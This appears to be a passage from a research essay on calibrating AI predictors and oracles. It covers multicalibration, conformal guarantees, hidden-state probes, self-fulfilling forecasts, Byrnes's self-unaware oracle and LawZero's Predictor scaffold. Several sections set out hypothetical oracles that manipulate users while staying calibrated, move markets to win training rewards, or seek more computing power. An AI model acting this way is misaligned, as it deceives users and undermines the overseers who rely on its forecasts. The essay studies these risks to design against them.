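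Comparing the accuracy of the insider and the outsider isn't enough to show how much an outside module loses by ignoring the predictor's states, because the less accurate of the two may still have information the other lacks. Agolli illustrates this with an invented case of 1,000 conclusions that a critic has questioned. An agent's self-assessment judges 920 of them correctly, but it has no access to an internal signal that also helps separate sound conclusions from unsound ones. The self-assessment is wrong on 57 of the 101 conclusions where it favors rejection and the signal favors keeping, so following it in every case would waste the information the signal adds.

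A better experiment would therefore add the states to a strong outside module and measure the improvement:

1. Train the best available correctness model on the questions, the full answers and a long record of the judged model's results.
2. Train a second copy that also receives the judged model's internal states.
3. Train a third copy that receives the states of a different model of similar size, which has read the same questions and answers.
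4. Compare their Brier scores on all the test questions, including those on which the models agree.

The third copy is included because any capable model's states may help by adding knowledge about the question. If the second copy did better than the third, the difference would estimate what the judged model's own states add. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with larger outside models and longer records. If the difference shrank towards zero, outsiders could get the information elsewhere. Otherwise, the module would need access to the judged model's states to reach the best possible resolution.

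To test whether the predictor has to use the information itself, one could also train it on the same record to state its own probabilities. If its probabilities were clearly better than those of the copy that reads its states, the copy would have missed something.

The test should include long tasks as well as exam questions and trivia. An outsider can often judge a short answer from its own knowledge, but may have much more trouble judging a large program that took the predictor many hours to write. The predictor's privileged information could matter more for such tasks, unless an outsider can find the same information in the written record of the work.

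## Whether a past record covers new kinds of question

Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 medical statements a probability of 90%, and 900 turn out to be true. Its record as a whole is calibrated. But 980 of the statements were routine, and 895 of those were true. The other 20 concerned treatments that nobody had tried yet, and only 5 of those were true.

So the 90% is slightly too low for routine statements, which are true 91.3% of the time, and far too high for statements about untried treatments. If a user asks only about such treatments, the statements given 90% will be true 25% of the time. The expected calibration error over all 1,000 statements is still zero, and the Brier score hardly reflects the problem, since giving each kind of statement its own correct figure would improve the score only from 0.090 to 0.081.

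Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a language model's answers about computer security that their system had rated 70–80% likely to be right. The average rating was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the ratings looked calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

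### Why past calibration should continue

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a reason to trust a good record that needs only counting. Take a fixed population of forecasts, together with their outcomes, and consider every possible sample of d forecasts from it. The fraction of samples whose average error (forecast minus outcome) is lower than the population's by at least ε is no more than

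e^(−dε²/2)

If the forecasts in the population are 20 points too high on average, they will appear less than 5 points too high in at most 0.4% of samples of 500. A good record of that length therefore rarely comes from a badly calibrated population, and most later samples from the same population will be calibrated too.

The argument fails for the user who asks only about untried treatments. By the same formula, fewer than 1.5% of the possible sets of 20 statements have an average error as large as this user's, but the user didn't choose the set at random.

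New questions can come in a different mix from those in the record, or they can be of a kind the record doesn't contain. If untried treatments rose from 2% to 20% of the questions, only 78% of the statements given 90% would be true. A clerk who had noted the kind of each statement could correct for this by publishing 25% for statements about untried treatments and 91% for the rest. But if the record contained no untried treatments, no one could calculate the 25% from the record alone.

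### Calibration within many groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. They were concerned about discrimination. A bank could give everyone in a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan, which would be calibrated but would hurt the members who were almost certain to repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a long list, and the groups may overlap. For each group S and each stated probability v, it requires that

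|v − P(Y = 1 | stated v, case in S)| ≤ α

where α is the tolerance. The formal definition allows some exceptions for probabilities that rarely come up within a group. The list can include any group that a simple calculation can pick out from the data, such as statements about treatments, statements about children, and statements about treatments for children.

A basic algorithm starts with any predictor and corrects it step by step:

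1. Compare each stated probability with the observed frequency, separately within each group.
2. Find the mismatch that does the most harm to the Brier score, and replace that probability with the observed frequency for the cases in that group.
3. Check all the groups again, because the change may have upset a group that overlaps with the first.
4. Stop when every mismatch is within the tolerance.

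In the medical example, the first step changes 90% to 25% for untried treatments. Each correction lowers the Brier score on the record by the share of cases it affects times the square of the change. Here that is 0.02 × 0.65² = 0.0085. The score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. Because each check depends on earlier results, the algorithm could begin to fit chance patterns in the record. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this with methods from data privacy, which limit how much any single case can affect the result.

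Multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. The number of groups matters much less, because the number of cases needed grows only with its logarithm, so going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles the cases needed.

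However, this measure of error weights each group by its size. Untried treatments make up 2% of the statements and are off by 65 points, which counts as an error of only 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.013. A predictor with a permitted error of 0.02 could therefore pass without changing its 90%. Ensuring that a group this small is within 10 points requires a permitted error of 0.002, and so about 1,000 times as much data.

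A small group of statements can be enough to show that a probability is wrong, but not enough to show what the right one is. Finding only five true statements out of 20 practically rules out a real frequency of 90%, but the margin of error around the observed 25% is about 19 points in either direction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may guarantee nothing useful for a group if there are too few examples of it or the data don't identify its members.

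Someone also has to think of the right groups. Topics are an obvious choice. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, so the two errors cancel out on average. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. On four question sets, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone.

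Grouping answers by their reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, even though the correction never used the topics. Signs of how the model reached an answer might therefore help with topics that nobody thought to list. But this did not test new topics, because the corrections came from questions in the same four sets.

### Guarantees for individual cases

A patient would prefer a guarantee about their own case to one about a group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will probably lower their blood pressure. Conformal prediction can ensure that 95% of these ranges are right across all patients. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients.

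Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that if a method guarantees 95% coverage for every individual patient, without any assumptions about how the outcomes arise, its ranges must be infinitely wide on average. This holds when patients differ in continuous measurements, such as exact weight, so that no two are identical. The record then contains nobody exactly like the next patient, so it cannot rule out that the next patient would respond completely differently.

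Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 90% coverage in *every* group that makes up at least 2% of the patients. One crude way to get it is to aim for 99.8% coverage overall. The ranges then miss in about 2 cases out of 1,000, and even if both misses fall in the same group of 20, that group still has 90% coverage. They proved that no method can do essentially better. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the ranges must be nearly twice as wide as ordinary 90% ranges.

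Useful guarantees are possible if people choose a limited list of groups in advance, such as age bands or patients similar to the one in question. One method calculates a range for each group the patient belongs to and uses the widest. This works well if the groups are simple enough for the length of the record, but if the list can pick out almost any combination of recorded cases, the ranges become as wide as the crude ones.

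Yes-or-no questions need a different guarantee, because a range of outcomes that contains both "yes" and "no" is useless. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) therefore looked for a range that contains the true *probability*. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), that paper showed that if no case ever recurs exactly, such a range can't be narrowed beyond a certain width, however long the record grows. With one outcome per case, no one can tell from the record whether every statement has a 50% chance of being true, or whether half are certainly true and half certainly false with no visible pattern.

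These limits apply equally to a predictor that monitors itself. Its internal states are more measurements of each case, and no method can turn them into a guarantee for individual cases without assumptions. A self-model could still do better in practice, but its success would depend on a regular relationship between its signals and the predictor's errors.

### Correcting forecasts as outcomes arrive

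A clerk can adjust to new kinds of question as the outcomes come in, without having to anticipate them. Suppose 900 of the first 1,000 statements are true, but every question after that concerns untried treatments, and only 25 of the next 100 statements are true. A clerk who uses the whole record will then publish 84% (925/1,100). A clerk who uses only the last 100 outcomes will publish 25%, with a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points because the record is so short.

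*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) credits Gibbs and Candès with an adaptive version of conformal prediction in 2021, which corrects itself in response to recent hits and misses. Asch and colleagues used this kind of correction for weather forecasts. It works even if conditions change abruptly, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that its guarantee is weaker, covering only the average over the whole stream of cases. If untried treatments make up 2% of the stream, the average can be right while most answers about them are wrong.

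The method also needs the outcomes soon. Asch and colleagues proved that

|miss rate − target| ≤ (b + τη)/(ηT)

Here T is the number of forecasts, τ is how many forecasts later each outcome takes effect, η is the step size, and b is the width of the range containing all outcomes. With b = 1 and η = 0.01, the limit is (100 + τ)/T. After 10,000 forecasts, the limit is about one percentage point if each outcome affects the next forecast, but 11 points if each outcome takes effect 1,000 forecasts later.

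The predictor's probabilities go uncorrected until the first outcome arrives. If a clinical trial takes ten years, users will rely on uncorrected probabilities for that long. By then the predictor and the treatments may both have changed, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* stresses that late feedback helps only if it is still informative. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that tracking every prediction still awaiting an outcome takes resources, so a system with limited capacity will lose some outcomes. Doctors may also try only the treatments to which the predictor gave a high probability, in which case the other treatments will produce no outcomes.

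### Correctness models on new question sets

Correctness models can generalize further than a lookup table because they learn from the content of questions and answers. Xiao and colleagues trained a correctness model on eight language models' answers to the MMLU exam, then tested it on trivia questions from TriviaQA. It was less well calibrated than a correctness model trained on TriviaQA itself, with an expected calibration error of 0.105 compared with 0.023. But it separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, with an AUC of 0.896 compared with 0.895.

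Its ranking of the answers still held on the new questions, but its probabilities were miscalibrated, so a simple recalibrator could correct them. Fitting one to 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 marked answers, reduced the error to 0.031. This approach could help anyone who can get a few hundred outcomes of the new kind, but that many may not exist for untried treatments.

The correctness model had smaller errors on new language models than on new questions. On MMLU answers from two models that were not among the original eight, its errors were 0.017 and 0.029 without any adjustment. This fits the earlier finding that it relied mostly on the question and the answer, and much less on which model had answered.

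Two other papers also show that calibration on familiar questions does not reliably predict calibration on new ones. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that outside assessor models and probes of internal states improved calibration on the kind of task they were trained on, but the gains did not consistently carry over to new coding and factual questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested methods that learn from how often a model's answers agree with one another. When the language of the questions changed, its best method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's token probabilities. But on new mathematics sets, a variant that did well on familiar data did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities.

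### Whether an inner signal carries over

A defender of self-models can argue that a predictor might detect that a question is unfamiliar even if the clerk has no category for it. Suppose some internal signal is strong when the predictor has little information about a subject, and routine statements with a strong signal were true only 40% of the time. If the signal is also strong for untried treatments, a module that uses it will publish 40% for them. That is 15 points too high but much better than 90%, and the module needed no outcomes for untried treatments to produce it.

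The predictor or the module still has to learn from some record that this signal goes with a 40% success rate, and that rate may not hold for other kinds of question. Treating unfamiliar questions as uncertain can make a predictor underconfident, because most statements like "this untried treatment will not cure the disease" are true, however unfamiliar the treatment is. A predictor can also be overconfident because a question seems familiar. For example, a model may have been trained on a great deal of text about aspirin and about a certain cancer, although nobody knows whether aspirin treats that cancer.

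The best evidence that an inner signal can carry over comes from Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They used only TriviaQA to train a simple probe on Qwen3-14B's internal states, read after the model finished reasoning and just before it answered. They then tested the probe on three other sets of factual questions.

| Question set | Share of answers right | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of probe |
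|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's accuracy fell sharply on the new sets, and the probe's probabilities fell with it. An outside recalibrator, isotonic regression, was fitted to the model's stated confidence on TriviaQA. Its error was 0.013 on TriviaQA but averaged 0.274 on the other three sets, compared with 0.056 for the probe.

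This comparison puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because the recalibrator had only the model's stated confidence. A correctness model that reads the question and answer might have been able to get the same information as the probe, but Xi and colleagues didn't test one. The probe is also an outside module. When Xi and colleagues trained the model to state the probe's figures itself, its average error on the new sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113, which is still about twice the probe's error.

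All four sets consist of factual questions with short answers, so the change in conditions was fairly small. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer right. It also failed to detect consistent errors, giving an average probability of 67% to wrong answers that the model chose however the multiple-choice options were ordered.

A larger change in the task can destroy the signal. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two language models to judge whether programs the models had written were correct, and trained probes to predict whether each verdict was right. The probes were trained on algorithm puzzles and then tested on practical tasks that use software libraries. The AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.480 for one model and from 0.829 to 0.478 for the other, so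 neither probe did better than guessing. Recalibration fixed the correctness model on TriviaQA, but it can't fix these probes because they no longer rank right verdicts above wrong ones.

Smaller changes did less damage. Changing only the programming language lowered the probes' average AUC from about 0.77 to 0.67. The probability the models gave their own verdicts barely changed, but it had never been very informative, with AUCs of about 0.64 and 0.54. Campos and colleagues also looked for the part of the internal state that controls the verdict. A probe of that part was clearly more robust to a new programming language for one model but not for the other, and neither version carried over reliably to new kinds of task.

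Two other studies point to similar limits. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a probe of a forecasting model was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093. The probe was still better calibrated on questions from two new news sources, but its error rose to 0.064 on one and 0.140 on the other. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe was more likely to miss a failure when the model lacked the ability to solve the problem than when it had come close. Probes may therefore miss more failures on new kinds of question, where lack of ability may be the main cause of error.

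Researchers could test whether an inner signal helps with new kinds of question by repeating the experiment that adds a model's internal states to a strong correctness model, but leaving entire kinds of question out of the record. They would need dozens of kinds, because a method that works on three new kinds may fail on a fourth, and adding more questions of the first three kinds would not reveal the failure. Some kinds should break the usual link between unfamiliarity and error, such as easy questions about obscure things and unanswerable questions about famous ones.

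The researchers would measure calibration separately within each new kind of question, first with no outcomes from it and then with 20, 100 and 500. If the module with the model's own states were clearly better calibrated before any outcomes were available than modules with no states or with another model's states, the inner signal would carry over to new kinds of question. If the difference disappeared after 20 outcomes, it would matter only where outcomes are very scarce. Putting the reliability estimate inside the predictor would be justified only if the predictor, trained on the same record, stated better probabilities for the new kinds than the module that reads its states.

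## Whether a self-unaware oracle's probabilities can be trusted

A self-unaware oracle cannot hold an estimate of its own reliability as an estimate about itself, so people who want one have to keep it outside the oracle. Whether they can trust the oracle's probabilities depends partly on what they mean by trust. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes wrote that the answers "may be imperfect" but would not be manipulative. Manipulation concerns how the oracle chooses its answers, while calibration concerns whether events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so an oracle can be non-manipulative or calibrated without being both.

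### Harmless errors and calibrated persuasion

An oracle that reported the square of every probability would mislead its users, even if it never chose an answer for its effect on them. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is usually wrong, even though it can't try to influence anyone.

A manipulative oracle can also be calibrated, though this is less obvious. Suppose an oracle can identify which 30 of 100 new drugs work, and doctors will prescribe any drug it gives at least a 50% chance of working. If it reports accurately, it gives 100% to each of the 30 good drugs and 0% to the rest, and doctors prescribe 30 drugs. A manipulative oracle could increase sales by giving 50% to each of the 30 good drugs and 30 useless ones, and 0% to the other 40. Doctors would then prescribe 60 drugs. This oracle is still perfectly calibrated, because half of the drugs given 50% work and none of those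 given 0% do.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies an expert who knows the true chances and a listener who follows the expert's forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test. If the penalty for failing the test is large enough and the events follow a stable random process, the expert can choose which cases with different true chances to merge, and announce their average chance. But in the long run the forecasts cannot be more extreme than the true chances.

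In one of their examples, a financial platform forecasts whether the market will be in a high or a low state, and the state stays the same from one day to the next 95% of the time. The true chance of a high state is therefore always 5% or 95%. The platform gains from a reputation for precise forecasts, but vague ones keep users on the site for longer. For some weightings of these two aims, its best calibrated strategy is to announce only 15% and 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it announces 15% eight times in nine and 85% the other time, and it does the reverse when the true chance is 95%. On the days with a forecast of 15%, the market is high

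8/9 × 5% + 1/9 × 95% = 15%

of the time, so the platform passes the test.

The merging reduces resolution. The platform's Brier score is 0.1275, and announcing the true chances would lower it to 0.0475. But users who see only the platform's forecasts cannot tell that a better score was possible. Calibration still gives them some protection. Jain and Perchet show that people who act on calibrated forecasts do at least as well in the long run as they would by always taking the same action. The doctors, for example, are better off than if they had prescribed all 100 drugs.

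A good calibration record is therefore little evidence that an oracle isn't manipulating its users. Evidence against manipulation has to come from how the oracle works or how people trained it, but those facts reveal little about whether its probabilities are right.

### Where the oracle's calibration could come from

If good prediction is enough for calibration, the oracle needs a world-model that fits the questions but doesn't need a model of itself. If calibration also requires a recalibrator or an estimate of the oracle's competence, an outside module can provide either, as the controller on the ground did for the pilot.

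None of the three views therefore rules out a calibrated self-unaware oracle. But an outside module needs a record of outcomes, and so does anyone checking whether the world-model is calibrated without such a module. The questions Byrnes had in mind would produce very few outcomes.

### Questions that nobody can score

Suppose users ask an oracle, "If a group without access to any AI oracle cures cancer in the next ten years, how will it do so?" The oracle gives a 5% probability to a combination of therapies X and Y. If nobody cures cancer, there is no outcome to compare with the 5%. If the users try X and Y themselves and succeed, their cure doesn't count because they had access to an oracle. Even an unrelated laboratory's cure might not count, since the laboratory may have read the oracle's answer in a newspaper. Byrnes added the condition about oracles to make the answers safer, but it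 also makes them almost impossible to score.

Being unable to verify what would have happened in an imagined world can affect an oracle's training as well as the checking of its predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that training may then favour a version of that world that is easy to predict over one that is accurate.

Users can get some outcomes to check the oracle's probabilities against by asking about smaller steps. For example, running a trial would answer the question "If a trial combines X and Y, will tumours shrink in at least half of the patients?" To avoid learning only about proposals the oracle rates as likely to succeed, users could also run trials of some randomly chosen proposals with low probabilities. But small errors in the probabilities of the steps compound when users multiply them together. If a scenario has ten steps and the oracle gives each a 50% chance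 given the ones before, the whole scenario gets about 1 in 1,000. If the true chance of each step is 45%, the right figure is about 1 in 2,900.

Another option is to test the oracle on the past. Researchers could train a copy only on documents written before 1920 and ask it which treatments for diabetes would succeed in the following decade. They would need many questions, and would have to include treatments that failed, or the test would reward optimism. Even then, a good record on the medicine of the 1920s might not carry over to cancer today, just as the record on routine medical statements did not carry over to untried treatments.

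### Picking the most probable scenario

To find a cure, the interface code compares a huge number of scenarios and returns the one the oracle rates most probable. Suppose that 100 scenarios each have a true probability of 1%, and errors in the oracle's calculations put half of them at 0.5% and half at 1.5%. The estimates are right on average, but the search will always return a scenario with an estimate of 1.5%, which is 50% higher than its true probability.

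Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It gets worse as the search gets larger. If errors follow a bell curve, the largest of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 1,000 averages about 3.2.

The estimates in this example are right on average among scenarios with the same true probability. To be calibrated, each estimate would have to match how often scenarios given that *estimate* come true. A calibrated oracle would give 1% to all 100 scenarios, so the search could not pick out an overestimate. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a remedy that works this way, which is to use Bayes' rule to correct each estimate for its likely error and then rank the options by the corrected estimates.

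But correcting each estimate separately may not be enough. In *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, Lu and Deng (2016) consider an experiment that compares ten treatments. The true effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with half of their variance coming from a factor that all ten treatments share. The measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the best treatment scores 3.25, Bayes' rule applied to that score alone gives an expected effect of 3.25/(1 + 4) = 0.65. But the other nine scored lower, which suggests that the shared factor is low, and the correct figure is 0.40. If the treatments share measurement errors instead, low scores for the other nine suggest that the measurements were too low, so the winner is probably better than its own score alone would suggest.

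The problem disappears if each probability already takes account of everything the search uses. Let D be all of that information and S a scenario. Then

P(S happens | D, the search picks S) = P(S happens | D)

The search is a fixed procedure applied to D, so anyone who knows D can work out which scenario it will pick. Learning the result adds no information, so it cannot change the probability. Dawid made this argument in 1994, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves a version of it for companies that use experiments to decide which product changes to launch.

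The argument covers selection that happens after the oracle has formed its probabilities, but not selection of the data it learned from. If people toss a coin in many batches of ten and report only a batch with nine heads, those heads are much weaker evidence of a biased coin than nine heads from an unselected batch. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) cites a proof that selection matters when all the experiments share one unknown success rate, as these batches do. An oracle that learns about drugs from journals that mostly publish successes would similarly have to allow for the unpublished failures.

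*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the Bayesian remedy also requires the assumed prior to match the true one, and that people tend to assume too wide a spread. Suppose the true effects and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A treatment that scores 2 then has an expected effect of 1. Someone who thinks the effects have a standard deviation of 2 will expect 1.6.

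Finally, a real oracle will only approximate P(S | D), and a search through millions of scenarios will tend to find those where the approximation is too high. A recalibrator could correct this, but its record should consist of past *winners*, the scenarios that earlier searches selected. In the example from Lu and Deng, a table based on all treatments that scored 3.25 would give 0.65, which is too high for the best of ten. Users could also have a second model, trained on different data, re-estimate the winner's probability. The search did not select for that model's errors, so they are less likely to favour the winner.

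### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose a city has an 80% chance of a disease outbreak if nobody publishes a forecast. People who hear a forecast take precautions, and every ten points on the published figure lower the chance by six. If the published probability is q, the chance of an outbreak is therefore

f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

An oracle that ignores the effects of its answers will give 80%, and publishing this lowers the chance to 32%. The forecast is 48 points too high, although the oracle's model of the disease is perfect. The only accurate forecast is 50%, the solution to q = f(q).

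A simple recalibrator would take a while to settle at 50%. If a clerk publishes last season's frequency as each new forecast, the forecast goes from 80% to 32%, then to 61%, then to 44%, with the swings shrinking each time. If people reacted so strongly that raising the forecast by ten points lowered the chance by more than ten, the swings would grow instead.

There can also be several accurate forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true. Suppose it could publish a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a rise and be right in each case. All three forecasts would be calibrated, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for 10% or 90% and 0.25 for 50%. Training the oracle on the scores of its published forecasts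 would therefore reward it for moving the market.

When publishing a forecast affects the outcome, the two meanings of trust conflict. For the forecast to be accurate, someone or something must take that effect into account, but a self-unaware oracle is supposed to be unable to choose answers for their effects.

One solution, described in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, is for operators to randomly hide a small share of the predictions until the outcomes are known, and train the oracle only on those. The oracle then learns to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer. The scheme is slow. If operators hide one answer in 100, the 384 scored cases that the clerk needed for forecaster C would take 38,400 questions. Operators who want to know a hidden answer may ask the same question again in different words. And if two companies each have such an oracle, each oracle may allow for the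 other's published forecast, so hiding one oracle's answer doesn't remove the influence of forecasts. Even if the scheme works, the hidden forecast for the city will be 80%, which will still be wrong once someone publishes it.

The alternative is to choose the published number outside the oracle. Interface code can send the oracle the question "What is the chance of an outbreak if the newspapers report a forecast of 50%?" and repeat it with other values until the answer matches the number in the question. The oracle only has to predict how people react to newspapers. If several numbers match, people can decide which to publish.

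Sometimes no forecast can match the probability that results from publishing it. For example, a government might rescue a bank whenever the published chance of failure is at least 50%, which lowers the chance to 10%, and otherwise do nothing, which leaves it at 80%. Any single forecast will then be wrong by at least 30 points, so users would do better to ask what will happen with a rescue and without one.

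### When the oracle reads its own record

If the oracle keeps taking in news, it will come across its own answers. Suppose it starts from even odds that a drug works, and its evidence raises the probability to 80%. It then finds a news report that an oracle in Mexico also gives 80%. If two experts each reached odds of 4 to 1 from independent evidence, their combined evidence would justify 16 to 1, or 94%. But the oracle in Mexico is the same system, so its agreement adds no evidence. The system can work this out without a concept of "me" if its world-model includes the fact that the Mexican oracle learned from the same data. Without that fact, it would count the same evidence twice.

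Its track record raises a harder problem. Suppose that drugs the oracle would give a 90% chance of working do so only 70% of the time. Each year, newspapers report the average gap to date between the Mexican oracle's published probabilities and the results. From the second year, users ask for the chance that a drug works *in light of the Mexican oracle's record*. The system works out that the Mexican oracle would calculate 90%, and subtracts the reported gap.

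| Year | Gap reported beforehand | Published probability | Drugs that work | Gap that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 2 | 20 points | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 3 | 10 points | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 4 | 10 points | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The correction removes the whole error in the second year, but adding that year to the record halves the average gap, so the next correction is too small. From then on, half of the original error remains every year. In *Naive Calibration*, Antler and Bachi model a person in a related position, who corrects new estimates using a dataset that includes her own previous estimates.

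An outside clerk who made the correction knows both numbers, and can easily avoid this by storing the original 90% with each outcome instead of the published figure. The record then continues to show that events originally given 90% happen 70% of the time. The system could do the same from third-person information if the newspapers printed both numbers and explained how they were related. It would have to keep track of what the Mexican oracle calculates, what its operators publish and which of these the record describes.

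### Whether a recalibrator breaks self-unawareness

An oracle stays self-unaware when a lookup table, correctness model or probe is added outside it, as long as nothing from that module feeds back into the oracle's world-model. This holds however much information the module contains about the oracle.

Information about the system could still reach it through the news. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested removing the system's influence from its data but doubted that this was practical. The commenter had worked for a company whose anonymised customer data met the legal standard, yet the company could still narrow down a customer's identity to about three people. Byrnes agreed that such cleaning was very difficult. He preferred to let the system learn about the effects of the Mexican oracle while keeping out any information about what the system itself was doing.

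Feeding the track record into the world-model is riskier. The record is only a set of facts about a machine in Mexico, and *Predictions & Self-awareness* argues that a predictor is unlikely to recognise itself in such facts. An animal in front of a mirror can match the image to an inborn sense of self, but a predictor without such a sense has nothing to match the facts to. However, training might create something to match them to. If the system has to predict the Mexican oracle's next answer, the best available guide is whatever the system is calculating at that moment. Training would then reward any connection between that calculation and the Mexican oracle, which would give the oracle the special status that Byrnes's definition forbids. It is safer to let information flow from the oracle to the recalibrator but not back.

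Some critics of oracle proposals object more broadly that an oracle has to learn new things to answer hard questions, and that to learn well it must work out what it knows, what it doesn't know and how to fill the gaps. They doubt that anyone could train a system to do this without also leading it to consider that it could answer faster with more computing power. A system that acts on that idea might try to acquire more computing power.

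This objection has some force against an oracle that directs its own learning, but much less against calibration, which requires only an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. The clerk's table can list 70% without a plan for improving that figure. Code outside the oracle can also find the gaps in its knowledge. It could use pairs of forecasts to measure the oracle's ignorance about each subject, as Johnson and colleagues did, and then choose what the oracle reads next. People would decide whether to buy more computers. This code might direct learning less efficiently than a system that understood its own gaps.

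### LawZero's Predictor

The most fully developed current design similar to Byrnes's oracle is the Scientist AI Predictor, from the AI safety organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind it. The Predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. It keeps no memory between questions.

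The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something someone said, so a claim that the Earth is flat becomes the fact that a certain website made that claim in a certain year. The Predictor has to give the claim itself a probability based on how well it helps explain the rest of the data. It can therefore learn to give probabilities to claims that nobody ever observes to be true or false, such as what someone intended, but this doesn't produce outcomes that would show whether those probabilities are calibrated.

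Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Its answers must depend only on its prior, its class of models and its data, not on their effects once released. Training must therefore never reward the Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make it come true.

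The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given the prior and a fixed dataset. The truth of most claims isn't available for training, but the posterior is well defined and doesn't depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. More computing power can bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, but only more informative data or a better prior can bring the posterior closer to the truth. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that an honest answer can be mistaken, so their use of "calibrated" is weaker than agreement with frequencies. For example, the forecaster who wrongly believes that the bag holds a mix of coins would count as honest.

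Three assumptions connect the posterior with the truth: at least one correct model of the world has a positive prior probability, the data become informative enough, and the causal mechanisms of the past also govern the future. The third assumption would let the Predictor handle new kinds of questions. For example, an untried drug follows the same chemistry as tested ones, but this helps only if the data have revealed the relevant chemistry.

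The Predictor's world-model contains special variables for its own released answers, and the Predictor must be able to predict their effects, so it is not self-unaware in Byrnes's sense. LawZero restricts what training can reward instead of what the Predictor can represent. This is close to the view Byrnes reached in 2021, that the danger lies in steps a system takes because of their effects on the world.

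Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as an intervention, as if someone had set the published number by hand. It can change the Predictor's probabilities for later events but not for earlier ones. The Predictor therefore cannot use its own released answer as evidence about what was already true, which avoids the double counting in the drug example. The code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a number q that satisfies

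q = Q(y | x, the scaffold releases q)

where Q is the Predictor's probability for statement y given the background x. This is the condition that gave 50% for the outbreak. If several numbers satisfy it, the scaffold chooses by rules that people have written down and checked, for example by preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none does, it can release the number that comes closest.

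The scaffold also uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without releasing an answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives 55%, but puts the chance of harm from releasing this figure at 30%, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. This rule tests whether an answer is dangerous, not whether it is uncertain, though Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining in safety-critical uses when the Predictor's approximation may be poor.

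The optimizer's curse could affect this check. If a scaffold considers many answers and releases the one with the lowest estimated harm, it will tend to choose answers whose harm the Predictor has underestimated. Exact posterior probabilities would not have this problem. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold to allow for errors in approximate probabilities.

### What remains unproved about the Predictor

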